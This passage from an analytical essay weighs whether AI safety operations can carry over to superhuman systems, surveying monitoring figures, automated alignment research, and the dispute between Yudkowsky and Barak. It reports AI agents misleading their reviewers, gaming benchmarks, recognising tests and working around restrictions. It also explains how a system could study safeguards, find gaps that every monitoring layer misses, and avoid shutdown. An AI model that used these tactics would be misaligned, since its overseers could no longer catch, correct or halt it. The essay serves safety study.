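Even so, gradual change can produce sharply different outcomes. One commenter pointed out that a quantity that shrinks slightly at every step approaches zero, while one that grows slightly at every step increases without limit. After 1,000 steps, a quantity multiplied by 0.99 each time is almost zero, but one multiplied by 1.01 is about 21,000 times its original size. An AI trying to gain resources faster than people can take them away might face a similar tipping point. If so, models just below and just above it would look almost the same in tests,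 but only the one above it would succeed.

The value of intermediate cases also depends on whether AIs become able to take over before they become able to hide their scheming. Another commenter imagined schemers that were fairly well allied with one another. Above a certain level of ability they could all wait undetected, but they would need a still higher level to take over. Researchers could then study only the schemers too weak to hide, and would have to hope that their methods worked on all the stronger ones. Models just below the hiding level would also be poor subjects, because if one stopped showing signs of scheming after a change in training, researchers couldn't tell whether the change had removed the scheming or made the model slightly better at concealing it.

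The commenter called this example relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible, and suggested as a partial remedy that researchers deliberately create schemers that don't share the others' goals. These schemers would have more reason to take risks or to accept a deal in return for revealing themselves. Barak agreed that scheming and collusion are among the harder things to study. He still expects useful results from current and upcoming models, though researchers may find that the problem gets worse with scale and has no good solution yet.

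If models instead become able to do serious damage while they are still bad at hiding, they will produce the visible failures that gradualists are counting on. The value of monitoring therefore depends more on which of these abilities comes first than on whether progress is smooth.

### Three failures after careful preparation

Yudkowsky published *Irretrievability* in May 2026, partly out of frustration that people kept responding to a claim he said he hadn't made. He calls a project "oneshot" if a bad enough failure rules out a second attempt. Using the examples of two space probes and a line of forts, he argues that clever preparation can reduce this difficulty but not remove it, just as wings lift an aircraft without making it weightless.

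NASA's Viking 1 lander had been on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade seriously. Its designers had made it able to receive new software by radio so that NASA could fix unforeseen faults. On 11 November 1982, NASA sent an update to stop the battery from discharging too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

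For AI developers, the equivalents of the radio link are pausing a model, rolling it back and retraining it. These can fix many faults, but not one that disables them. The analogy is imperfect because people can walk into a data centre and install several independent ways of shutting it down. It also understates the developers' problem, because Viking's update hit the antenna software by chance, while a superhuman system with a reason to avoid correction could look for the equivalent weakness. OpenAI's ability to halt a model in 35 seconds helps only as long as the model can't interfere with the system that halts it.

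The Mars Observer mission cost $813 million and took almost eight years from approval to launch in September 1992. NASA lost contact with the probe after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked small amounts of fuel and oxidiser vapour, which collected in the feed lines in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, knew the relevant physics and chemistry, and could run tests under conditions resembling space. Yudkowsky argues that even spinning the probe in a centrifuge and testing its systems in a vacuum chamber would not have reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

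Developers have one advantage over NASA here. Each probe was a new design for a new mission, but a developer can watch a model through millions of sessions of real work before building the next one. That should expose many more faults than ground tests could. But none of those sessions involves a system that could defeat its operators, which is the condition Yudkowsky worries about most.

Yudkowsky says that the move to a superintelligence with real power would change conditions far more than the move from a test chamber to space did. He also says that AI developers understand their systems much less well than NASA understood space. The second claim is hard to dispute, but he and Barak disagree about the size of the change, and Yudkowsky largely dismisses the opposing view as too stupid to defend openly.

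In 1929 France began building the Maginot Line, a hugely expensive chain of forts based on the lessons of the First World War. Yudkowsky thinks it would easily have stopped the Germans in that war. The French left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to take at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would leave time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans cut through quickly under air cover, and France fell. Experience had made French commanders confident of things that were no longer true, an example of negative transfer.

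Yudkowsky also uses the Maginot Line to answer the gradualists. France had only one attempt at the war, even though it could survive the loss of any one soldier and the German army crossed the border one battalion after another. The French therefore had many small "tries" and a continuous process to observe, but they had no time to learn from the first battalions and rebuild the forts before the next ones arrived. He makes the same point about a shoe start-up, which can redesign its shoe many times but usually gets one chance to succeed as a business.

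The Maginot Line is the closest of the three analogies, because it involves an opponent who looks for gaps. It also offers the gradualists some support, because the French had the evidence they needed before the critical try. As Yudkowsky mentions, some French war games had suggested that Germany might come through the Ardennes, but the French ignored them. Germany, too, had only one attempt, and its plan worked. A side with a single attempt can therefore succeed if it prepares better than its opponent, though that is little comfort if the opponent is superhuman. France recovered its independence because its allies were still fighting, but after a successful AI takeover, there might be nobody left to free humanity.

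Barak had complained that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents in nuclear reactors and spacecraft but never the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that came back. The same complaint applies to *Irretrievability*. The three failures it describes show that good preparation can fall short, but not how often. One commenter on the essay similarly objected that it argues only that AI safety could be incredibly hard, a much less extreme position than Yudkowsky seems to hold. Another replied that Yudkowsky has given his reasons for the stronger view elsewhere.

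Yudkowsky has an answer to the point about successful missions. He thinks serious engineers succeed partly because they refuse projects far beyond their abilities. An aerospace engineer asked to design a contagious virus that makes people biologically immortal would refuse, because scientists don't have a good enough theory of what the finished virus would look like. NASA's careful procedures can turn an idea that should work into one that does, but they can't supply the idea. If superintelligence is more like the virus than like a space probe, the success rate of space probes is no reason to feel reassured about it.

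Barak thinks people can manage complex systems with much less understanding than this. In his non-review he compares AI to Microsoft Windows, which has grown over decades to tens of millions of lines of code. Nobody fully understands Windows, as the continual discovery of new security flaws shows, but people can still use and shape it. The comparison works well for AI systems whose failures people can survive. Microsoft can manage without full understanding because it can patch Windows after an attack, but a developer could not patch an AI system after a takeover.

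### Learning something and learning enough

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a long list of obstacles. In a response that year, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Yudkowsky often moves back and forth between saying that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and saying that they can't learn anything useful beforehand. Christiano agreed with the first claim but expected people to learn a lot from earlier experiments and failures.

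The dispute resumed in the comments under *Irretrievability*. One commenter reread the 2022 list and found that it says people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but is extremely negative about what they could do with it. The commenter considered Christiano's summary a mild exaggeration. The 2026 essay is clearer. In it, Yudkowsky says that the Mars Observer might have failed even sooner without NASA's experience with earlier probes, and that this experience was still not enough.

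Another commenter illustrated the distinction with an analogy. If Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, Bob doesn't answer her by explaining that paintings bring in money. Similarly, examples of lessons that carried over from one model to the next don't settle the matter, because Yudkowsky can accept all of them, and value such lessons highly, while believing that developers won't gather enough of them in time.

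Several commenters concluded that the remaining disagreement is about degree, and that the essay does little to resolve it. One said its arguments can't establish how much would transfer to the conditions that matter. Sam Marks, whose earlier criticism of the "first critical try" framing was among those discussed, thinks that every level of AI capability carries some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker AIs can substantially change that probability. In his view, how much this work helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones in the ways that matter. Marks thinks Yudkowsky often explains how such preparation could fail but seldom addresses the best reasons for expecting it to help.

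According to another comment, Yudkowsky's side thinks that one important difference between the old conditions and the new would probably be fatal, which helps explain why sensible people disagree so widely. Optimists must think either that safeguards could withstand several such differences or that each is unlikely. Suppose a superhuman system might differ from earlier ones in 20 independent ways, each of which could defeat a safeguard. If each has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of avoiding all of them is about 82 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, that falls to about 12 per cent. But if the safeguards can survive any two of the differences, the chance that they hold is about 68 per cent, even at 10 per cent each.

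These numbers are only illustrative, and assuming independence is generous when the system may be searching for whatever its overseers overlooked. Still, they are a reason to think operational work could help most by building sets of safeguards that keep working after one or two fail, since developers have little control over how many things will change. Developers can practise on current models by deliberately disabling parts of those safeguards.

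One commenter argued that forecasters can usually learn something from similar past cases, so anyone who predicts that one future step will be crucially unlike all the earlier ones should have to argue for it. The commenter would count it as important evidence if safety staff at the leading developers found that they learned a great deal from each model about the next. But that evidence would only show how far lessons carry between systems that can't win. Yudkowsky and Soares have given a specific reason to expect an AI that can win to be different, which is that it has a new incentive. That reason deserves more weight than a bare claim that the future is unpredictable, but it doesn't establish how many AIs would act on the incentive.

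Marks thinks people will face these risks at only a finite number of new capability levels, ending in either catastrophe or a handoff to AIs that can deal properly with whatever comes next. The commenter who had stressed quantities also placed most of their hope in a handoff, and noted that it makes the first critical try harder to identify. That try could be the handoff as a whole, the first moment when AIs could take over if they all conspired, or the superintelligence that those AIs eventually build.

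## The case that AI systems will take over the operational work

The third position depends on handing safety work over to AI systems. If the handoff went well, people wouldn't need to keep up with superhuman systems. AI systems would monitor each new model, investigate its failures and repair it, and they would improve along with the models they oversee. Human operating practice would only have to work until the handoff.

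OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher and points out that such a system could also research safety and alignment. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope AI systems able to design their own successors will produce a breakthrough in AI safety. OpenAI, however, doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and it warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

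### Monitoring and investigation today

At Anthropic, AI already does nearly all the monitoring of other AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the company's figures for August 2026, when about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviews the agents' work afterwards and sends roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of those.

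That system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If so, it reads between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and people see about one in every one to two million. The figures cover what the monitors stopped or flagged, but not what they missed.

AI can also investigate incidents too large for people. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) describes a failure at Anthropic from May 2025 to April 2026. A classifier that should have blocked dangerous biological requests never ran on a system for collecting feedback from contractors, where about 50,000 people had 133 million conversations. A setting intended for internal tests had switched off the blocking and, by accident, the log entries that would have alerted staff.

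Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the stored conversations, which would take one person more than 1,000 working years to read at a minute each. People then audited 62 conversations that carried high-risk flags and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. But the original fault was mundane. Nobody had switched monitoring on for the system, so better AI monitoring would not have helped.

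### Obsolete lessons or inherited ones

The prospect of handing operational work to AI systems can lead to opposite conclusions about the work people do today. One is that its lessons will soon be obsolete. If AI systems can invent better safeguards in a week than people have managed in years, nobody will need the ones people built. Today's work would still help developers reach the handoff safely, but little of it would be worth keeping afterward.

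The other conclusion is that the automated operators will inherit the lessons. A brilliant new employee still has to find out what went wrong before they arrived and what their employer counts as good work. AI operators would also need incident records, test cases made from past failures, and standards for judging whether a repair has worked. If a developer kept poor records, its AI operators would have to rediscover old failures, perhaps in more dangerous models.

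Both views can be partly right. AI operators might replace OpenAI's trajectory monitor within a day and still learn a lot from the transcripts it collected. Experiments on automated research give some evidence of what AI operators would need from people.

### Repairing known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known problems to fix in small models, including deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs).

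For each problem, four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each one proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and submitted its code to a monitor for approval. It then trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

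share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that improved from 60 to 80 per cent would therefore have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

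For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though even these models were far from superhuman. The same methods also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all of the simulated conversations that Chen and colleagues used as a final check.

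Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose fixes. The researchers had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Each automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for each human researcher.

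The AI systems had an advantage in this comparison because they could test a method, see it fail and try again, while the people had to submit their ideas untested. The automated result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it partly reflects luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison. They see them as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, AI systems search for promising methods, and people refine them.

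Starting the automated researchers from a human idea didn't improve their results. The share of the gap they closed on sycophancy fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent without the survey of existing research, and from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent without the forum where they read about one another's attempts. Each condition had only one run, so the differences could be chance. But the results fit the view that AI operators will inherit lessons, because written records and good tests seem to have helped more than human guidance did.

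Another experiment comes closer to a handoff, because a slightly weaker model repaired a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions, and the best used only about 2,400 training examples. The repaired model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

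That is an impressive result for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the score. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index of AI capability. A handoff that led to superhuman systems would need many such steps, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether these repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks.

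### Work without a score to improve

Diagnosing an unfamiliar failure is more like open-ended research than like improving a benchmark score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of agents on such research. Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were each given the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model receives data unlike the data it was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, and more for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results.

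The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing faulty computing environments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with reasonable ideas, then abandoned the most ambitious after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five.

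Each agent could send its paper to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults human experts later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. An AI operator that handled incidents this way would keep patching symptoms, which is what Zvi Mowshowitz fears human developers will do.

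Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own views on how to answer the questions and knew that AI had written the work. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they found nearly all the same weaknesses. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

The companies' own figures also show that people still play a large part. OpenAI looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that its agents completed successfully in the months up to July 2026. More than half needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier made these judgements, so the figure is approximate. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue and whether to pause or deploy a system.

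Anthropic tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Mint reports that this share rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic produced the index itself from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today, it acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence for the conclusion of an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research. Work records are probably better evidence than a survey, but outsiders still need to check them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*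 that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

The index also covers all of Anthropic's AI research, not just safety. In one week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the computing power for the AI-driven part of that work. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and some safety research needs little computing power. Still, Claude could lead most of the company's research while doing fairly little safety work. Models would then improve faster without a matching improvement in the systems that oversee them.

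### Failures nobody has specified

An automated researcher needs to know what to fix. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to test for. Success on ten familiar problems therefore doesn't show that AI can find unfamiliar ones.

For example, an automated researcher trying to raise the scores of OpenAI's long-horizon model on the company's original evaluations would have had no reason to fix the model's habit of working around restrictions. It could have started on that problem only after OpenAI wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, so the automation would have depended on operational work.

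Chen and colleagues suggest ways to automate this step too. One is to train a model to forecast failures by having it predict what went wrong in each past generation from what developers knew about the one before. Another is to build a tool that turns a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test for it. Both would depend on good incident records, which is a strong reason to think AI operators will inherit today's lessons. However, a forecaster trained on these records would learn only from failures that people noticed, in models that were unable to take over.

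One test per incident may not be enough. When the automated researchers tried to improve only one benchmark, they didn't find a fix that worked more generally. Developers who want to leave useful test cases should therefore record the same failure in several settings.

Failures that take longer to appear are harder still. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, each attempt needed only half an hour of training, so 150 attempts in a row would take 75 hours. If a failure appeared only after two days of agentic work, 150 attempts would take 300 days. Running them in parallel would be faster but cost much more. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research could then progress more slowly than capabilities research, where useful feedback is easier to get.

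### Checking an adviser who knows more

Even if AI operators learn to find new failures, people would still need to know whether to believe the operators. Alignment researcher John Wentworth illustrates the difficulty in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* with a medieval lord whose enemy has discovered gunpowder. The lord sees someone run water through a pile of dung and mix what comes out with coal and brimstone, which looks to him no more dangerous than a shaman's ceremony.

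One AI adviser tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to judge between them, even if they debate in front of him. He could make some of the powder himself, but he would be mixing possible explosives on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust. AI developers would be in a similar position if two monitors disagreed about a superhuman model's research and nobody on staff could follow either explanation.

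The lord could first ask both advisers questions whose answers he can check. Planted-fault tests do this for monitors, and they would quickly expose an incompetent one. They are less informative about a competent but dishonest adviser, because it could answer the easy questions truthfully and lie only when that would gain it something important.

The lord could also rely on a chain of advisers, each only a little more knowledgeable than the last. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 resembles one link in this chain. This seems a better answer, because a small gap in ability makes each adviser easier to check. But the lord can check only the first adviser. If that adviser misjudges the second, the lord will probably never find out, and every later adviser will depend on that mistake.

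*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that when a task is hard to supervise, flawed human judgement can let an automated researcher's errors pass unnoticed. Chen and colleagues cite this as a reason for choosing problems with benchmarks, which people have to trust in place of judging each piece of work themselves.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives an example of that trust going wrong. A software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while the software fails silently. An automated researcher that tries hundreds of repairs against the same tests could similarly find one that only hides the problem. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues guarded against this with a separate audit and a benchmark the automated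 researchers never saw. A real handoff would also need someone to write fresh tests.

Asking another AI to check the work helps less if both have the same weaknesses. Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 for both the automated researchers and the monitor that looked for cheating. The monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these involved rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but in eight the researcher tried to mislead its reviewer. If the monitor missed half of all cheating, the true rate would be nearly 5 per cent. The missed cases would also be hard to find, because a monitor built from the same model as the researcher may judge the same tactics acceptable, even if the two don't coordinate.

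Developers could use monitors from different companies, although these may still share some faults. They can also measure what the monitors miss. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes instructing an AI system to sabotage research and checking whether the usual oversight catches it. This would provide the measure of missed sabotage that Anthropic's monitoring figures lack. The test would reveal less about sabotage that nobody thinks to try, and Chen and colleagues note that their own researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

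Another, broader objection to using AI to solve alignment (sometimes called alignment bootstrapping) is that it applies untried methods to a problem of unknown difficulty, when failure could kill everyone. Even if alignment turns out to be easy, the methods are still untried and failure could still kill everyone. And the more work people give to AI, the harder it becomes for them to tell whether the plan is working.

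Nobody knows how hard alignment is for human researchers either, so that uncertainty isn't a reason to prefer them. Developers are also starting to try the methods, and can keep trying them on weak models whose failures are survivable. But human researchers could stop when they no longer understood what they were doing, while automated research might continue with people still nominally in charge.

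### Whether people still understand the work

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight well before AI produces anything that experts can't understand. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher says that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing.

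These are anecdotes, but Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. Bodkin and colleagues analysed leading open-source AI projects themselves and found that code output had grown while human reviewers were making fewer comments per line. Open-source projects may not be typical of AI companies, and fewer comments don't necessarily mean less understanding.

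The companies' automation figures don't show whether the people supervising AI systems understand how the work was done. Claude can "lead" a task even if its supervisor doesn't understand how it did the work. OpenAI's count of interventions has the same limitation, because a person can tell an agent to try again knowing only that the result was wrong.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test understanding directly. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it, much as in a thesis defense. The staff couldn't use AI to answer. They would need to deeply understand the design and how it works in practice, and know the findings well. Somebody on the team would have to understand each key aspect, but no one person would have to understand them all.

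If the team failed, it would have to stop developing that work and hold back any release that depended on it until it corrected the problem. After repeated failures, it would lose its authority to release anything and have to roll back affected releases. Auditors would examine only a sample, to keep the burden modest.

Applied strictly, these audits would prevent a complete handoff, because people would have to understand whatever work the auditors chose. Supporters of a handoff could object that this gives up its main benefit, safety research that people couldn't do themselves. As a compromise, AI systems could design repairs that nobody fully understands, as long as people understand the tests those repairs must pass.

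Bodkin and colleagues don't expect staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because the industry doesn't yet understand them well enough. A team could therefore pass even a strict audit by explaining exactly how it retrained a model, without knowing why the model now behaves better or whether it will continue to.

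## What each kind of operational lesson assumes about the system

A repair that nobody can fully explain may still work on the next model if the two models are similar in the ways the repair depends on. Monitors, response teams and incident records may also remain useful under that condition. Much of the dispute about transfer is over which of these similarities a superhuman system would lack, and whether anyone would notice in time.

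Operational work depends on five conditions. Failures have to be visible, and operators have to understand what they see. Operators also need time to respond before the harm is done and a way to stop the system. Finally, the failures have to be accidents, because if the system chooses its actions based on where the safeguards are, past success is much weaker evidence of future success.

A tool such as OpenAI's trajectory monitor depends most on failures leaving traces it can read. If a model stops writing its plans in readable text, a monitor that reads those plans has little to examine. A tool that halts a model also depends on the model being unable to interfere with it.

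Procedures depend on failures that people can notice and survive. Developers can build an evaluation from an incident only after it has happened, and they also need the model to behave in the evaluation as it does in real work. Staged release also requires harm to show up among the first users, so a fault that takes years to appear could pass every stage.

Institutional capacities depend less on any particular model. A team with the authority to pause a system can pause a much more capable one, if it can still decide before the harm is done. But the team also needs to be able to judge whether an alert is serious, and the company needs to be able to manage without the system during a pause.

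Knowledge of how models fail is useful only if later models fail for similar reasons. OpenAI learned that its models follow instructions less reliably over long sessions. That lesson will help with a later model that also loses track of its instructions, but not with one that keeps track of them and breaks them when it predicts that nobody is checking.

| Kind of lesson | What it depends on most | How it could weaken gradually | How it could fail at once |
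|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Failures leave readable traces, and the system can't disable the tool | Models reveal less in their written reasoning | A new design moves the reasoning out of view |
| Procedures | Failures appear early, and models behave in tests as they do in use | Models get better at recognising tests | A model begins to act on that recognition |
| Institutional capacities | People can judge alerts and act before the harm is done | Work outgrows the reviewers, and the company comes to rely on the system | An upgrade makes the system too fast for the existing response |
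| Knowledge of how models fail | New models fail for the same reasons as old ones | Familiar failures become rarer and new ones replace them | A model begins to choose its actions to suit gaps in the safeguards |

### Slow drift and sudden gaps

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) describe examples of both gradual and sudden weakening. They applied established safety engineering methods to an imaginary but typical AI company whose agents write much of its code. They count control as lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes in time to prevent serious harm.

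In one example of safeguards gradually weakening, staff grant more and more exceptions to the rules on what agents may do. They remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, and they keep the same review requirements while the amount of AI-written code grows. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but all of them respond to the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster and weariness with false alarms, so safeguards that should back one another up weaken together.

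A model upgrade changes the agents' behaviour overnight, while the monitors are still calibrated to the old model. This mismatch can occur each time a company starts using a new model internally, even if nobody makes a mistake.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and haven't confirmed that either pattern occurs inside a real company. Both seem plausible, though, and they call for different responses. A company can track drift by counting exceptions and measuring how long alerts go unanswered. To deal with an upgrade, it has to test the safeguards on the new model before staff rely on them.

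Some abilities may also appear suddenly. A network that memorises times tables improves a little with each entry, but one that learns the general method can immediately multiply numbers it has never seen. If the ability to find gaps in safeguards appears suddenly too, a steady record over several generations would give little warning of it.

### Stopping a system in time

Some of the requirements that Carlucci and colleagues derive would hold at any level of capability. Their method starts from losses the company wants to avoid, lists the hazardous conditions that could cause them, and turns each hazard into a rule. One hazard is a system that acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. The corresponding rule amounts to this:

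time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is done

The rule applies to a coding assistant and would apply equally to a superintelligence, but the way to satisfy it changes. With a slow assistant, a person can approve every command. In the company descriptions that Carlucci and colleagues used, monitors reviewed most agent sessions after they ended, with human review about 30 minutes later. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions in half an hour, and one ten times as fast takes 1,800. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's trajectory monitor could pause a session in progress, and Anthropic's monitor checked each action before an agent carried it out. The original tools had become too slow, but their replacements had to satisfy the same rule.

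If overseers can't keep up, Carlucci and colleagues say the company should slow the system down or hold back its outputs until they can. As systems improve and work faster, they will spend more of their time waiting. Suppose one action in 200 could affect safety, and each must wait 30 minutes for a person. An agent that acts every ten seconds will work for about 33 minutes between waits, so it will be idle nearly half the time. An agent ten times as fast will be idle 90 per cent of the time.

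The company could replace the person with a faster AI reviewer, but it would then have to trust the reviewer. It would also have to know which actions to hold for review, and a superhuman system might cause harm through a step that nobody had thought was relevant to safety.

Another rule is that the company must never depend on the system in ways that would prevent it from rolling the system back or shutting it down. This is fairly easy to follow while staff can return to an older model, but it would be much harder if the AI also ran the monitoring and maintained infrastructure that nobody else understood. Carlucci and colleagues also warn against shutdown procedures that need the system's cooperation, since even an ordinary program can delay its shutdown indefinitely if it has stopped responding.

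People need the authority to stop a system as well as the technical means. In the published safety frameworks, Carlucci and colleagues found an official who could approve temporary internal use before a full audit, but nobody with a matching power to restrict use. Companies may have given someone that power privately. If they haven't, even a fast halting tool would go unused while people worked out who had the authority to use it.

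### Random faults and a system that looks for gaps

A safeguard that covers 99 per cent of cases will stop 99 in 100 random faults. Its effectiveness against a system that is looking for the remaining 1 per cent depends on whether the system can find those cases. Similarly, a fence with one gap will hold most wandering sheep, because few of them happen to reach the gap, but it won't hold a person who walks along the fence looking for a way out.

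A system can find a gap by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63 per cent after 100 attempts and over 99 per cent after 500. If the first failed attempt raises an alarm and operators pause the system, it gets only one attempt, and its chance stays at 1 per cent. This is a good reason to investigate minor violations, even when they did no damage.

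But a capable system might find the gap by studying the safeguard, without making any failed attempts. As Carlucci and colleagues note, OpenAI has acknowledged that its internal coding agents can inspect the documentation and code of their own safeguards. A system that has found the gap this way may succeed on its first attempt, with no earlier alarm to warn operators.

Extra layers also protect less against a system that searches for a way past them, even if the layers' random misses are independent. The system needs to find only one action that every layer misses, and it can then choose that action every time.

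Methods borrowed from other industries are limited by what they assume about the system. One method that Carlucci and colleagues use assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and they say that an agent adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate that assumption. Analysts can estimate some risks from human attackers because they have decades of information about cyberattacks, but they have no comparable record of AI systems causing a catastrophic loss of control.

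A system can search for gaps without being hostile or secretive. OpenAI's long-horizon model looked for ways around its restrictions while openly explaining what it was doing. Its failures weren't random, but people could see them, so the operational loop still worked. Today's models may therefore give operators some practice with systems that search for gaps, though not yet with ones that hide their search well.

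Training is also a kind of search. It tries out variations in a model's behaviour and strengthens whatever scores well. If a gap in the scoring lets bad behaviour score well, training may find and strengthen that behaviour even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

### How training can hide a problem

John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that this kind of selection can stop developers from learning from failures. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. He accepts that this fixes some problems. But people can penalise only the faults they notice, so training favours the ones they tend to overlook. Developers then see fewer problems to correct. Wentworth stresses that this can happen even with weak models, because people often overlook things.

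Suppose a model has 100 bad tendencies and its developers can see 80 of them. They train against these until only 8 are visible. If training removed the other 72, the model now has 28 bad tendencies, 20 of them hidden. But if a quarter of the 72 only became hidden, it has 46, 38 of them hidden. In both cases, the developers see a 90 per cent drop in visible bad tendencies.

If developers train each new model to stop the misbehaviour they see, the misbehaviour they observe will tend to fall to zero, which will look like progress whether or not anyone has fixed the cause. OpenAI's practice of turning incidents into evaluations has this weakness if developers keep training until the model passes.

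Wentworth considers the objection that, by this argument, humanity should already have died out, since companies reward employees for hiding problems all the time. He replies that humanity has survived because wiping out the species with twentieth-century human capabilities is hard. His reply explains why hidden problems haven't been fatal, but it leaves out how often people uncover them. Auditors and journalists find problems partly because they don't share the company's incentive to keep quiet. Developers could copy this independence by keeping some tests entirely separate from training, although the separation weakens if they keep retraining until a model passes those tests too.

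A model can also behave correctly for a reason that will later make it behave incorrectly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an AI agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin at the right end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. More practice on the same kind of level could not have revealed the difference, because both behaviors lead to the coin.

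### Models that recognise tests

If a model can tell when it is being tested, problems can disappear from tests but remain in real use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, reported signs of this. During one part of training OpenAI's o3 model, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote about being in one rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

In March 2026, OpenAI published a closer study of that rise. o3 increasingly reasoned about how someone might be grading or monitoring it, even though this part of its training was meant to improve capabilities, came before any safety training and included no alignment tests. OpenAI calls this metagaming, after players who use knowledge from outside a game to choose their moves. The company thinks such reasoning may help models earn rewards in general, in which case further training could keep producing it.

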